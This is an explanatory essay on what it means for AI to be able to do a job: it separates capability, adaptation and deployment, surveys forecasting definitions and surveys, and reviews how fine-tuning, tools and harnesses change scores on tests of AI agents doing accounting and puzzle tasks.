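# Whether an AI could replace a mathematician in principle or in practice: the gap between capability and deployment

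## What it means to say an AI could do someone's job

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, long the most famous open problem in mathematics, that he had developed with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that two organisations certified the proof by computer a day later. Mathematicians still have their jobs, and the newsletter Understanding AI predicted that they would spend the following months studying the proof for insights.

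Both facts can hold because "AI could do this job" is an ambiguous sentence. People use it to make at least three different claims:

- A job is *automatable after adaptation* if an AI system could do it once people have spent time and money fitting the system to the work. That may take further training, special tools, changes to the workflow and a staged rollout, in which the system gets wider permissions step by step as it proves reliable.
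- An AI system is *drop-in capable* if it could do the job at once, with only the accounts, systems and instructions that a new employee would get.
- A job is *automated in use* if AI actually does it, whatever route led there.

"Automated in use" describes what happens in workplaces today. "Drop-in capable" and "automatable after adaptation" describe what would happen if somebody tried to automate the job, the first on a small budget and the second on a much larger one. The *capability-to-deployment gap* is the time, money and work needed to get from a job being automatable after adaptation to an AI being drop-in capable, or to the job being automated in use.

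### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is a single piece of work, such as matching a bank statement against a ledger. Official classifications have settled definitions of jobs and occupations. In its national classification, the Maldives Ministry of Finance defines a job as the tasks and duties that one person performs or is meant to perform, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are very similar.

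Jobs classed as very similar can still differ a lot. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, one occupation covers about 1.6 million jobs. Some clerks keep an organisation's entire books, while others work for larger companies and handle only incoming bills or only outgoing invoices. An AI system might do one of those jobs and fail at another, so "AI can do bookkeeping" would be true or false depending on which job the speaker meant.

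An AI's success at a task is weak evidence that it could do the whole job, because the task outsiders notice may not be the hard part. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis writes that the proof of what he ranks as his second-best theorem took a few pages of fairly ordinary group theory once the preliminaries were right. He offers it as a counterexample to the belief that proving theorems is the hard part of a mathematician's work.

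Exams are even weaker evidence. In 2023, GPT-4 averaged 85.1% across four professional accounting exams when given ten worked examples in its instructions. A person who scores that well usually has many other abilities that employers care about but the exam doesn't measure, such as noticing that a document is missing. A machine with the same score may lack them.

### Models, harnesses and agents

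A *model* is the trained program at the core of an AI system. It takes in text or images and produces text. A model by itself can explain depreciation, but it can't open a company's ledger. *Fine-tuning* changes a model by training it further on examples or feedback from a particular kind of work, such as several thousand corrected month-end accounts. A *harness* (sometimes called a scaffold) is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts without changing the model itself. An *agent* is a model in a harness that takes many steps by itself towards a goal. *Adaptation* is all the work of fitting a general model to one job, including fine-tuning, building tools, writing instructions and rearranging who does what.

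*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests such an agent on bookkeeping tasks inside ten invented companies, each frozen at the end of a month. The harness gives the model a request and access to 91 tools for reading spreadsheets and PDFs, sending mail, running code and using accounting software. When the model calls a tool, the harness runs it and returns the result. This repeats until the model sends a message with no tool call, which counts as its answer.

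In one run, an agent built on the model Muse Spark 1.1 was asked to check how a law firm had recorded costs it had advanced for its clients. The agent took 19 turns and made 41 tool calls. It reconciled the ledger with the general accounts and caught a minor labelling mistake, but it missed the error the task's designers had planted, which was $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees booked as an expense when they belonged on the balance sheet. It never opened the document containing the controlling authorisation, and it took a zero balance in the relevant account as a sign that nothing needed correcting.

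Some kinds of adaptation may help more than others. Benchek and colleagues also tried a second harness, which they built with the finance company Ramp to mirror a real accounting deployment. For instance, it blocks identical repeated requests and lets helper agents read files in parallel. Scores rose by only 1.2 percentage points on average. The researchers sorted 74 failures by the three best models and found that most were errors in reasoning and none came from misusing a tool. They were more hopeful about training models specifically for accounting, but did not test this.

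### What would count as evidence: a bookkeeper at a small firm

A bookkeeper at a building firm with twenty employees would, by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' description, record the money coming in and going out, assign each item to an account, reconcile the records and produce reports. The bookkeeper may also run the payroll, prepare invoices, make purchases and chase overdue bills, which means talking to clients. The bureau lists integrity among the important qualities for the job because bookkeepers control a firm's financial records and have to guard against misuse of its money.

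The owner would test whether an AI system is drop-in capable in this job by treating it as a new hire. The owner would give it a login to the bank, the accounting software and the mail, tell it how the firm does things, and check the books after several months. New clerks typically learn on the job, often beside an experienced one, so it is fair to allow the system a few weeks of corrections and answered questions. But if a programmer has to spend a month connecting it to the firm's payroll software, that is adaptation, and the system has failed the drop-in test even if it works well afterwards.

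The test by Benchek and colleagues comes close to part of this trial. Forty-two accounting experts wrote 160 tasks, with short requests like those an accountant gets at work, and each model tried each task eight times. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the marking criteria on average. That average makes it seem more usable as an employee than it was, because the models rarely got a whole task right. No model got more than 21.5% of the tasks fully right at least once in eight tries, or more than 2.6% fully right all eight times. The last figure matters most to an owner who has to sign the accounts. In one failure, Claude Fable 5 accepted a programme director's report as a donor's written authorisation and released $15,000 of restricted money. The researchers conclude that an agent which is usually correct "cannot yet close the books unsupervised".

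I think these numbers are a fairly strong sign that the models of mid-2026 were not drop-in replacements for bookkeepers, but that they don't measure how far short the models fell.

Benchek and colleagues deliberately chose hard tasks, keeping those on which three leading models had scored low. They also left out every task that needed a human in the loop, so asking or failing to ask a sensible question could not affect an agent's score. In AccountingBench, an older test designed more like a real job, the research group Penrose asked models to close the books of a real business, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*. Its scores date from 2025 and are weak evidence about current models.

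Showing that the job is automatable after adaptation requires different evidence. One working case is enough, provided that someone outside the project has checked its records and the total time and money spent are known. These totals matter because a claim with no limit on time or money is almost impossible to refute. Whenever a system fails, its defenders can answer that it needed more adaptation.

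The accounting company Pilot (2026) says it has such a case. According to its press release, its system runs a small firm's bookkeeping from first set-up to monthly close "with zero human intervention", and draws on a decade of keeping books for more than 7,000 businesses. *Pilot touts Meridian, says AI comparable to seasoned accountant* (Gaetano, 2026), a trade press article, repeats the claim but attributes it to the company. Until someone outside the company checks the claim, it remains a vendor's account of its own product.

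If it is accurate, the decade of bookkeeping was part of the adaptation, and the case doesn't show what a general model could do on its first day. The general model needed that decade, but the finished product may need little more adaptation, so a new customer who connects a bank account and gets finished books within hours may experience it as a drop-in worker. A vendor with many customers is more likely to pay for adaptation than a single firm is. If adaptation cost $500,000 (an invented figure), a building firm would be spending ten years of a bookkeeper's median pay to replace one person. Spread over 7,000 customers, the same sum comes to about $71 each.

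To find out whether a bookkeeper's job has been automated in practice, we would look at payrolls and time sheets. The evidence would be firms where nobody keeps the books any more, including anyone at the vendor who quietly corrects the entries. Test scores, whether high or low, cannot settle the question.

### Why the claims do not form a ladder

If a system is drop-in capable, the job is automatable after adaptation, with the amount of adaptation needed being zero. A job that is automated in use is also automatable after adaptation, since somebody has already automated it. But drop-in capability and automation in use do not imply each other, so the three are not stages that a job must pass through in order.

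Much of bookkeeping was automated even though no software could step into a bookkeeper's job and start work. *AccountAgent* (2026), a paper on an AI accounting assistant, traces this automation through spreadsheet macros, software that reads text from scanned documents, and rule-based bookkeeping programs, though the final part of the monthly close was not fully automated. Companies reorganized the work around these tools. According to MIT Sloan, computers took over many of the tasks of bookkeepers and accounting clerks between 1980 and 2018, and total employment in these roles fell by a third.

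The opposite is just as possible. An agent could be able to do the job now and still get no work, because the owner does not trust it with the bank login or because it costs too much. In one experiment by Benchek and colleagues, with a cap of $50 per task, Claude Fable 5 cost an average of $32.36 per run, while Muse Spark 1.1 cost $5.25 and scored within four points of it. Whether either saves money depends on how long the task would take a clerk, whose median pay is $23.66 an hour according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

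### Replacing, assisting and changing a job

AI replaces a worker when an employer no longer needs a person for the work. It assists a worker who keeps the job and uses AI to do parts of it faster or better. For *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, the newsletter Understanding AI interviewed Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student who pays $200 a month for an AI tool that searches the literature, fills gaps in proofs and reviews his drafts. He chooses the project and the methods beforehand, so the tool is assisting him even when it proves something he would have struggled to prove himself.

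An AI that only assists each worker can still replace some of them. If it does half the work of a firm's four bookkeepers and the firm has no other work to give them, the firm may keep only two. Two people would then lose their jobs even though the AI does not do anyone's whole job, and the two who stay would do a different job from before.

Automation's effect on the workers in an occupation depends on which tasks it removes. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks, two occupations that computers transformed over the same decades. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment grew by 175%. The outcomes differed because removing simple tasks leaves a job that demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify for it, whereas removing expert tasks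 leaves work that more people can do, and competition pushes pay down. Autor (2026) points out that counting the tasks a computer could take over would have predicted similar outcomes for both groups.

Mathematicians' work has long changed in this way. In a 2014 book that Understanding AI quotes, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg wrote that many calculations once counted as research but no longer did once computers could do them. Mathematicians moved on to other problems. If a profession redefines its work whenever machines become able to do part of it, the claim that AI can do what mathematicians did in 2014 is separate from the claim that it can do what they do now, and evidence for the first will always come sooner.

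### Why it matters which claim is meant

Two forecasters can agree on every fact about AI and still give dates years apart for when it could do someone's job. One means when the first system could do the job after costly adaptation, and the other means when employers will stop hiring people for it. Readers who see only the dates will think the forecasters disagree about the technology.

The two claims also have different implications for wages. A drop-in system would put pressure on a bookkeeper's pay even at a firm that never bought one, because the owner could switch next week and both sides would know it. If the job can be automated only after adaptation, the owner's threat to switch is much weaker, at least until a vendor has paid for the adaptation and can sell the result cheaply.

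Governments face the same ambiguity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes growing concern among lawmakers, economists and the public that AI will replace white-collar workers, and mathematicians have a specific reason to worry. Two of the people who spoke to Understanding AI pointed to a White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. If AI were drop-in capable as a mathematician, a department that lost a post would lose little of its output. If the job is only automatable after adaptation, the department would save a salary, but the work would not get done until somebody had paid for the adaptation.

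## How researchers define a job that AI could do in principle

A forecast of when AI could do a job depends on how much adaptation the forecaster assumes. Some researchers' definitions set a deadline for the adaptation, some require it to pay for itself, and some leave the time and cost unspecified.

### A year to build, or a year to fit in

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. The survey asked 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues when each of 39 tasks would become feasible for AI. A task counted as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", whether or not any lab would choose to.

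Each respondent considered four tasks and gave three estimates for each, for instance the years by which success would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. The averaged curves gave AI an even chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years, by around 2045, and of solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, by around 2050. These were two of only six tasks, out of 39, with expected dates more than ten years away.

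This definition of feasibility suits research better than it suits most jobs. A lab reaches the milestone once it has a system that can prove such theorems, even if nobody installs the system anywhere. A lab could also build a system that reconciles accounts without ever connecting it to a building firm's bank, payroll and mail.

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* also allows a year, but that year includes the time needed to fit AI into the workflow. Davidson examines how fast AI might go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. He counts a task only if AI can "readily" perform it, meaning that the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and could be made "within 1 year if organisations made it one of their priorities". He explicitly excludes tasks that AI could do "in principle" but only after people had done a lot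 of work to restructure workflows and prepare suitable inputs.

Davidson's standard is therefore looser than drop-in capability and stricter than automatability after adaptation. If a programmer needs a month to connect an AI bookkeeper to the payroll software, the system isn't drop-in capable, but it may still readily do the work. If the firm would need three years of reorganisation, the job is automatable after adaptation, but AI can't readily do it.

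The profit condition also makes the answer depend on whether the payer is a single firm or a vendor with thousands of customers. Davidson doesn't specify whose profit he means.

He also needs a way to add tasks up, since "half of all tasks" means nothing until somebody decides how much each task counts. He weights each task by what people earned while doing it in 2020:

weight of a task = the sum, over everyone who does it, of hours spent on it × hourly pay

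This measure weights each task by the wages paid for the time spent on it, so a bookkeeper who earns $23.66 an hour and reconciles accounts for ten hours a week adds about $237 a week to the weight of reconciliation. Proving theorems has very little weight because few people are paid to do it. An AI that could do all of pure mathematics would barely raise the percentage, while one that could chase overdue invoices might raise it noticeably.

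Davidson leaves the cost of running the AI out of his definition because he expects it to be low. A chip that rents for about $1 an hour does roughly 10¹⁴ calculations a second, and a standard estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵, so ten such chips could match the brain's computation for about $10 an hour. He concedes that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run, in which case it would be more useful to track when automation becomes profitable. Running costs matter in bookkeeping, for example, where an average run of the best model tested by Benchek and colleagues cost more than a clerk's median hourly pay.

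He also separates performing a task from fully automating it. A single copy of an AI might perform half of all tasks without replacing many people. AI could fully automate a task only if there were enough computing power to match everything people now produce. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion of similar quality.

### Automatable, automated or drop-in

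Some forecasts set no limit on adaptation. In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023, Habryka asked three forecasters when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years. Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy gave 13, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch gave 40.

The question fixes the list of jobs at those of 2023, so nobody can defend a forecast by pointing out that the jobs have changed. It also leaves out physical work, which avoids a dispute about robots. But it doesn't specify whether "able to replace" means able to replace immediately or after two years of custom engineering.

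Ability and use were still confused. In the comments on *AI Timelines*, a reader asked why Kokotajlo expected four years between 99% automation and a thousandfold rise in humanity's energy consumption. Habryka replied that this was partly because the forecast concerned when the jobs could be automated, not when they would be. Kokotajlo then explained that he expected 99% of remote tasks to become automatable first, and 99% of all tasks soon afterwards, possibly within the same month. He expected actual automation to come later.

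In that reply, Kokotajlo described the original forecast as covering remote *tasks*, although Habryka had asked about jobs. During the dialogue itself, Cotra gave a probability of about 25% that "drop-in replacements" for 99% of remote jobs would exist within three or four years, whether or not anyone had deployed them. A drop-in replacement needs almost no adaptation, so she was using a stricter standard than the question required.

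These differences probably explain little of the tenfold spread between the medians. The three spent most of the dialogue on other matters, including how much computing power advanced AI would need, how well it would transfer skills to unfamiliar work, and how long practical work would delay it. The loose wording matters more for tracking the forecasts over time. In a later comment, Erdil moved his median for "the complete automation of remotable jobs" from 40 years to 30, citing faster progress than he had expected. That phrase could mean either that AI can do the jobs or that it does them.

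### Measures that keep a person in the job

Economists often ask how much AI could speed up a worker, which avoids having to imagine the worker gone. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated the tasks in a US government database of 1,016 occupations for their *exposure* to language models. People who knew the models well did one set of ratings, and GPT-4 did another. The raters sorted the tasks into three groups:

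- *E0*, no exposure: the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- *E1*, direct exposure: a person using the model through ChatGPT or a similar interface could do the task in half the time or less, at the same quality.
- *E2*, exposure with added software: the model alone wouldn't halve the time, but software built on top of it could.

"The same quality" means that whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. The researchers chose the 50% threshold partly because raters found it easy to apply, and they call it somewhat arbitrary.

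They then scored each occupation in three ways. The lowest score is the share of its tasks in E1, and the highest is the share in E1 or E2. The score they mostly use is E1 + 0.5·E2. It counts a task that needs extra software as half, because building that software takes further investment. A job with ten equally important tasks, two in E1, four in E2 and four in E0, would score 20%, 60% and 40% respectively.

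The half weight is a convention that treats software that takes an afternoon to write the same as software that takes a decade. Eloundou and colleagues do not predict when anyone will build it. By the human ratings, 3% of US workers have more than half of their tasks exposed to the model alone, but up to 49% have half or more exposed when the raters assume extra software and other kinds of generative AI.

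The E1 ratings also look unreliable for single tasks. The human raters and GPT-4 agreed about 81% of the time on whether a task belonged in E1, but because each put only about 15% of tasks there, they would have agreed about 75% of the time by picking that many at random. The correlation between their ratings was 0.22 for E1 and 0.65 for E1 + E2, which suggests that raters found it easier to agree on whether AI could ever help with a task than on whether it could help without new tools.

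A job's exposure to AI doesn't show that AI could do the job. A person still does the exposed tasks, possibly in half the original time, and the researchers deliberately don't distinguish tools that assist workers from tools that displace them. They also warn that most of their analysis fails if a list of tasks poorly describes what people do at work.

Human and machine raters had trouble rating tasks such as meetings and negotiations, where AI could help only if several people changed their habits, and decisions where rules or norms call for human judgement. The definition of exposure doesn't cover these cases because it mentions neither workflow nor permission. *Measuring AI’s Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) similarly argues that existing exposure measures don't cleanly separate whether AI can do a task, whether anyone could physically deploy it and whether institutions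 would permit it. It proposes scoring the three separately.

### What each definition allows

| Definition | Time for adaptation | Money for adaptation | Changes to the workflow | Human help once it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible task (Grace and colleagues) | Under a year | What a top lab can spend | Not mentioned | Depends on the task |
| All tasks or all occupations (Grace and colleagues) | No limit | No limit, but the machine must do the work more cheaply than people | Not mentioned | None |
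| 99% of remote jobs (Habryka) | No limit | No limit | Not mentioned | Presumably none |
| "Readily" performed task (Davidson) | Up to a year | Must be profitable | Included in the year | None, if AI is to automate the task fully |
| E1 (Eloundou and colleagues) | None | None | Not mentioned | Up to half the original time |
| E2 (Eloundou and colleagues) | No limit | No limit | Not mentioned | Up to half the original time |

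No simple rule converts one of these measures into another. E1 allows the least adaptation and is among the measures that allow the most human help, so AI could assist at once in a job whose tasks all fall under E1. The job might still need its worker, however. By contrast, the AI Impacts questions about all tasks and all occupations allow no human help and put no limit on the effort of building the machines.

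### The same event, seventy years apart

Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would outperform people at everything, wording the question in two ways. Some respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

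The two dates should be close together. An occupation consists of tasks, or is itself one large task, so machines that could do every task would seem to leave no occupation out of reach. In all three surveys that AI Impacts ran between 2016 and 2023, the dates for a 50% chance were decades apart:

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
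| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecasts for occupations were also less steady. They moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in one year.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, and they list several candidates. One is that respondents ignored the instruction and thought about adoption when they read "full automation of labor", the survey's name for the occupations milestone. If that were the only cause, respondents would be predicting about seventy years in which machines could do every job better and more cheaply but employers kept hiring people for some of them. Employers seem unlikely to turn down better and cheaper work for that long, except perhaps in a few protected professions.

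A difference in the instructions may also explain the gap. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people answering the other questions may have allowed for wars or other disasters. For this to explain the gap, they would have had to think disruption likely and expect it to delay progress by decades. Probably few of them read the question that closely.

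The questions that came beforehand look like a better explanation. People who forecast all occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They had then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and estimated when machines would be able to do it. The most common category, with 91 answers, was "Computer and Mathematical" occupations, which includes programmers as well as mathematicians. By contrast, respondents expected AI to manage most of the survey's specific tasks within ten years.

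Respondents may also have taken "task" to mean something narrow with a clear end, like reconciling an account, and "occupation" to include vaguer responsibilities, like noticing that a client is in trouble. Some may have counted physical work as part of occupations but not of tasks. If so, the two groups were forecasting different events, and both forecasts could be right.

Wording had large effects elsewhere in the survey. When Grace and colleagues gave people probabilities and asked for years, the estimated date for a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks was 17 years away, compared with 34 years when they gave people years and asked for probabilities.

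Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that the date of 2116 matches hardly any respondent's opinion. For the years 2080 and 2100, one large group put the chance that machines could do every occupation near zero and another put it near certainty, so the average falls between them. Among respondents asked for probabilities at fixed horizons, the median was 10% for all occupations within 50 years and 50% for all tasks within 40 years. Dates beyond the 2070s also depend heavily on the fitted curves, because half of the respondents had answered only for fixed horizons of up to 50 years.

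Adamczewski pools the answers to the two questions, which, with his other changes to the method, gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement. Pooling makes sense if both groups were predicting the same event and the wording added noise. If one group had narrow tasks in mind and the other had whole jobs, or actual adoption, 2073 is a compromise between answers to different questions. Adamczewski also found that the date for tasks has been reported far more widely than the date for occupations, so most readers will have seen only the earlier one.

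Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations with a cheap experiment. They would ask the same people both questions in random order, and show some of them the hard occupations first and others the easy tasks. Until someone runs this experiment, the forecasts for all tasks are poor evidence about when AI could do whole jobs.

### Does "in principle" mean anything without a limit?

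A sceptic can object that "AI could do this job in principle" is an empty claim. With unlimited time and money, programmers could write special software for every situation that a building firm's bookkeeper is ever likely to meet. They could have begun in 1990, and if the claim was already true then, we learn nothing from it about the AI of 2026. Most of the intelligence in the finished system would also belong to the programmers.

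The objection succeeds, or nearly succeeds, against the unlimited version of the claim. That version still means that no part of the work is permanently beyond machines, which matters to some philosophers, but it doesn't help an employer or a government plan.

The claim that an AI could do a job in principle becomes testable once somebody states what resources its builders may use. To take a bookkeeping example with invented numbers, the claim might be that five engineers with $1 million, starting from a model on sale today, could within twelve months build a system that keeps the books of a hundred small firms. The system could use at most one hour of human help per firm per month, and an outside auditor would have to accept the results. The claim has to specify the starting model because otherwise a better one might come out in month eight, and the builders would credit its abilities to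 their own adaptation.

Davidson's "readily" comes closest to this among the published definitions, but it is still difficult to test. The year in his definition begins when organisations make the work a priority, and most never do. A half-hearted attempt that fails doesn't refute the claim, so testing it requires somebody to pay for a serious attempt.

Any single deadline is also arbitrary, since a job that takes thirteen months to automate is hardly different from one that takes eleven. Forecasters could instead give estimates for several deadlines, such as the share of a job that AI could do after a day, a month, a year and five years of adaptation. Eloundou and colleagues do a crude version of this by reporting exposure both with and without extra software.

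After their dialogue, Kokotajlo and Erdil found a more precise question, which Kokotajlo posted as a possible bet in the comments on *AI Timelines*. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who doesn't write code, and he had many ideas for machine-learning experiments. He asked when AI assistants could replace the engineers he would otherwise need, writing and debugging the code while he designed the experiments and interpreted the results. He thought this would probably happen within 4 years, and by his account Erdil thought it probably wouldn't within 15. The question specifies who would use the AI and what work he would still do. It also excludes AI that needs months of custom engineering, because Kokotajlo couldn't do any.

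## What fine-tuning, tools and harnesses add to a model

Developers can adapt a model by changing what surrounds it, such as its instructions and tools, or by training it further.

### Changing what surrounds the model

The simplest way to adapt a model is to write better instructions. The owner of a building firm could give a model a page on how the firm records subcontractors' bills, followed by three bills that a bookkeeper has coded correctly. The model reads this text before every request but is not itself changed. The firm needs only the data somebody can write down in an afternoon. It pays for that person's time and for the longer prompt, since AI companies usually charge by the amount of text a model processes.

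Some developers give agents *skills*, which are folders of written procedures, templates and small programs that an agent can open when it needs them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills based on human expertise. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Mathematics and operations research had the smallest gain of the eight fields, at 9.7 percentage points, compared with 12.6 in office work and 14.2 in finance and economics. The gains would probably be smaller across office work in general, because the researchers dropped tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

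Three of the agents scored 8 to 12 points lower when they wrote their own skills before starting than when they had none. Records of past work may be a better source of skills. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) extracted skills from earlier agent runs, and the clearest gains on banking, consulting and legal tasks came from organised lists of a field's concepts and rules.

Most firms have more documents than fit in a prompt. With *retrieval*, the harness searches the firm's contracts, emails and past accounts and adds the passages that seem relevant. The firm has to supply the documents, and somebody has to build and maintain the search, which can't find rules that nobody wrote down.

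*Tools* let the model act. A programmer writes a function, such as one that posts an entry to a ledger, and describes it to the model. This requires little data and mostly takes the programmer's time.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a month of bookkeeping may exceed that limit, so the harness also has to provide *memory*. It can let the model keep notes, or it can replace a long history with a summary, which engineers call *compaction*. Adding memory requires no training data, and it can lower the running cost because the model doesn't have to work everything out again.

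The harness can also make *repeated attempts* at a task and select one result, either the most common answer or the one that a checking program rates highest. Ten attempts cost about ten times as much as one, and selection can only succeed if at least one attempt is right. In the bookkeeping test by Benchek and colleagues, the most successful model failed nearly four fifths of the tasks on all eight tries, so even a perfect checker could not have found a right answer to those tasks.

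### Changing the model itself

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model on examples of good work. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make similar work more likely. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a light version, which trains only a small set of added weights, takes a few hours on one specialised chip. Collecting good examples can easily cost more than the training.

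*Reinforcement learning* needs tasks and a way to score attempts at them, instead of finished examples. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes the choices that led to higher scores more likely. To train a model for an office job, engineers usually have to build an *environment*, a practice copy of the job's software and files. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two NVIDIA models, describes an environment for financial analysis in which the model searches company filings and submits answers with sources. Another model wrote practice questions from the filings, and an automatic check tested whether the questions had good answers.

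This technique can be expensive. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts at each task, 500,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 of computing per task in one training run, or $2,400 if developers use the task in five runs. Mechanize sells such tasks and argues that these computing costs justify paying more for good ones. The environment costs extra. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a mock copy of a food-delivery website costs about $20,000.

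### Measuring the gain in training compute

Researchers usually measure the gain from a technique by running the same model on the same tasks with and without it, then subtracting the scores. These gains are hard to compare across tests, since five points on an accounting exam and five points on a coding test may represent very different improvements.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*:

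compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the amount of computation used to train the original model. C′ is the amount needed to train a model that performs as well without the technique as the original does with it. In one experiment, a small model wrote 100 answers to each mathematical word problem and a trained checker picked the best. The small model beat a model trained with about 26 times as much computation but no checker, so the gain, C′/C, was more than 26.

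| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training computation | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one test, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times as high |
| Retrieval of similar text | Over 43 on one dataset, almost none on others | Under 3.3% | Less than 10% higher |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | From none to over 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
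| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times as high |
| An agent that searches through possible solutions | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times as high |
| Training on human demonstrations and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5 on at least some tests, and many had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computation used for the original training.

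These estimates are rough, and they describe models much weaker than today's. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running experiments, and the inventors of a technique may choose tests on which it does well. A high ratio can also mean that extra training barely helps on a particular test. One estimate for mathematics, from a fitted curve, was 1.2 million, and the researchers thought some of the estimates were implausibly high.

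The ratio is meaningless for tasks a plain model can't do at all. These include much office work, since no amount of training lets a model without tools post a ledger entry. The compute figures also leave out human labour. Training one checker to judge every step of a solution took about 0.001% of the original computation, but it needed 800,000 human labels, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

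### How much the harness matters

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how the model scored when ARC Prize, the test's maker, ran it in two harnesses in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. It scored 99.9% in a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's private reasoning between requests and to compact long histories. That run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 in the standard harness.

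Those are the best scores in each harness, and they come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the setting that produced 99.9%, Astra scored only 54.8% in the standard harness.

OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games in the standard harness, which discarded its reasoning after every move and eventually dropped old moves too. The score rose to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction. OpenAI has an interest in making its models look good, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support its explanation.

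Nobody tailored Astra to these games, so the higher score needed very little adaptation. A firm using Astra through OpenAI's own products would get the same memory features, so a fair test of whether it is drop-in capable should leave them on. The standard harness still serves ARC Prize's purpose of comparing models under equal conditions, but comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played in the standard harness.

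The choice of harness has mattered much less in some other tests, such as the bookkeeping test by Benchek and colleagues. *BankerToolBench* (2026) compared three harnesses on investment-banking work and found that the choice affected quality modestly but running time greatly. In coding, *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that a well-equipped harness beat a minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 points with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet. However, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another.

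Strong models probably need only a few things from a harness, and most general-purpose harnesses provide them. Removing one of them, such as memory in a long game, can ruin the score, while adding more features helps little.

### Adapting a model to office work

Tailoring a harness to one task can help far more, especially with a weak model. Yu and colleagues at the software company Salesforce tested this on seven business tasks, including payroll auditing and budget approval. A strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, analyzed the failures of a small model, Qwen3-Coder, and proposed changes to its harness. The researchers' system kept only the changes that raised scores on a separate set of tasks. Some changes added tools or blocked forbidden actions, and others spelled out the arithmetic step by step.

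With a tailored harness, the small model's average success on new tasks rose from 29.2% to 78.0%, and its success in payroll auditing rose from 13.9% to 81.7%. The strong model gained less from the same harness. Its average rose from 84.4% to 93.6%, and it gained nothing in payroll auditing, where it had already scored 97.4%. A firm would therefore have done better with the untailored strong model than with the small model and a tailored harness, though the small model would probably be cheaper to run.

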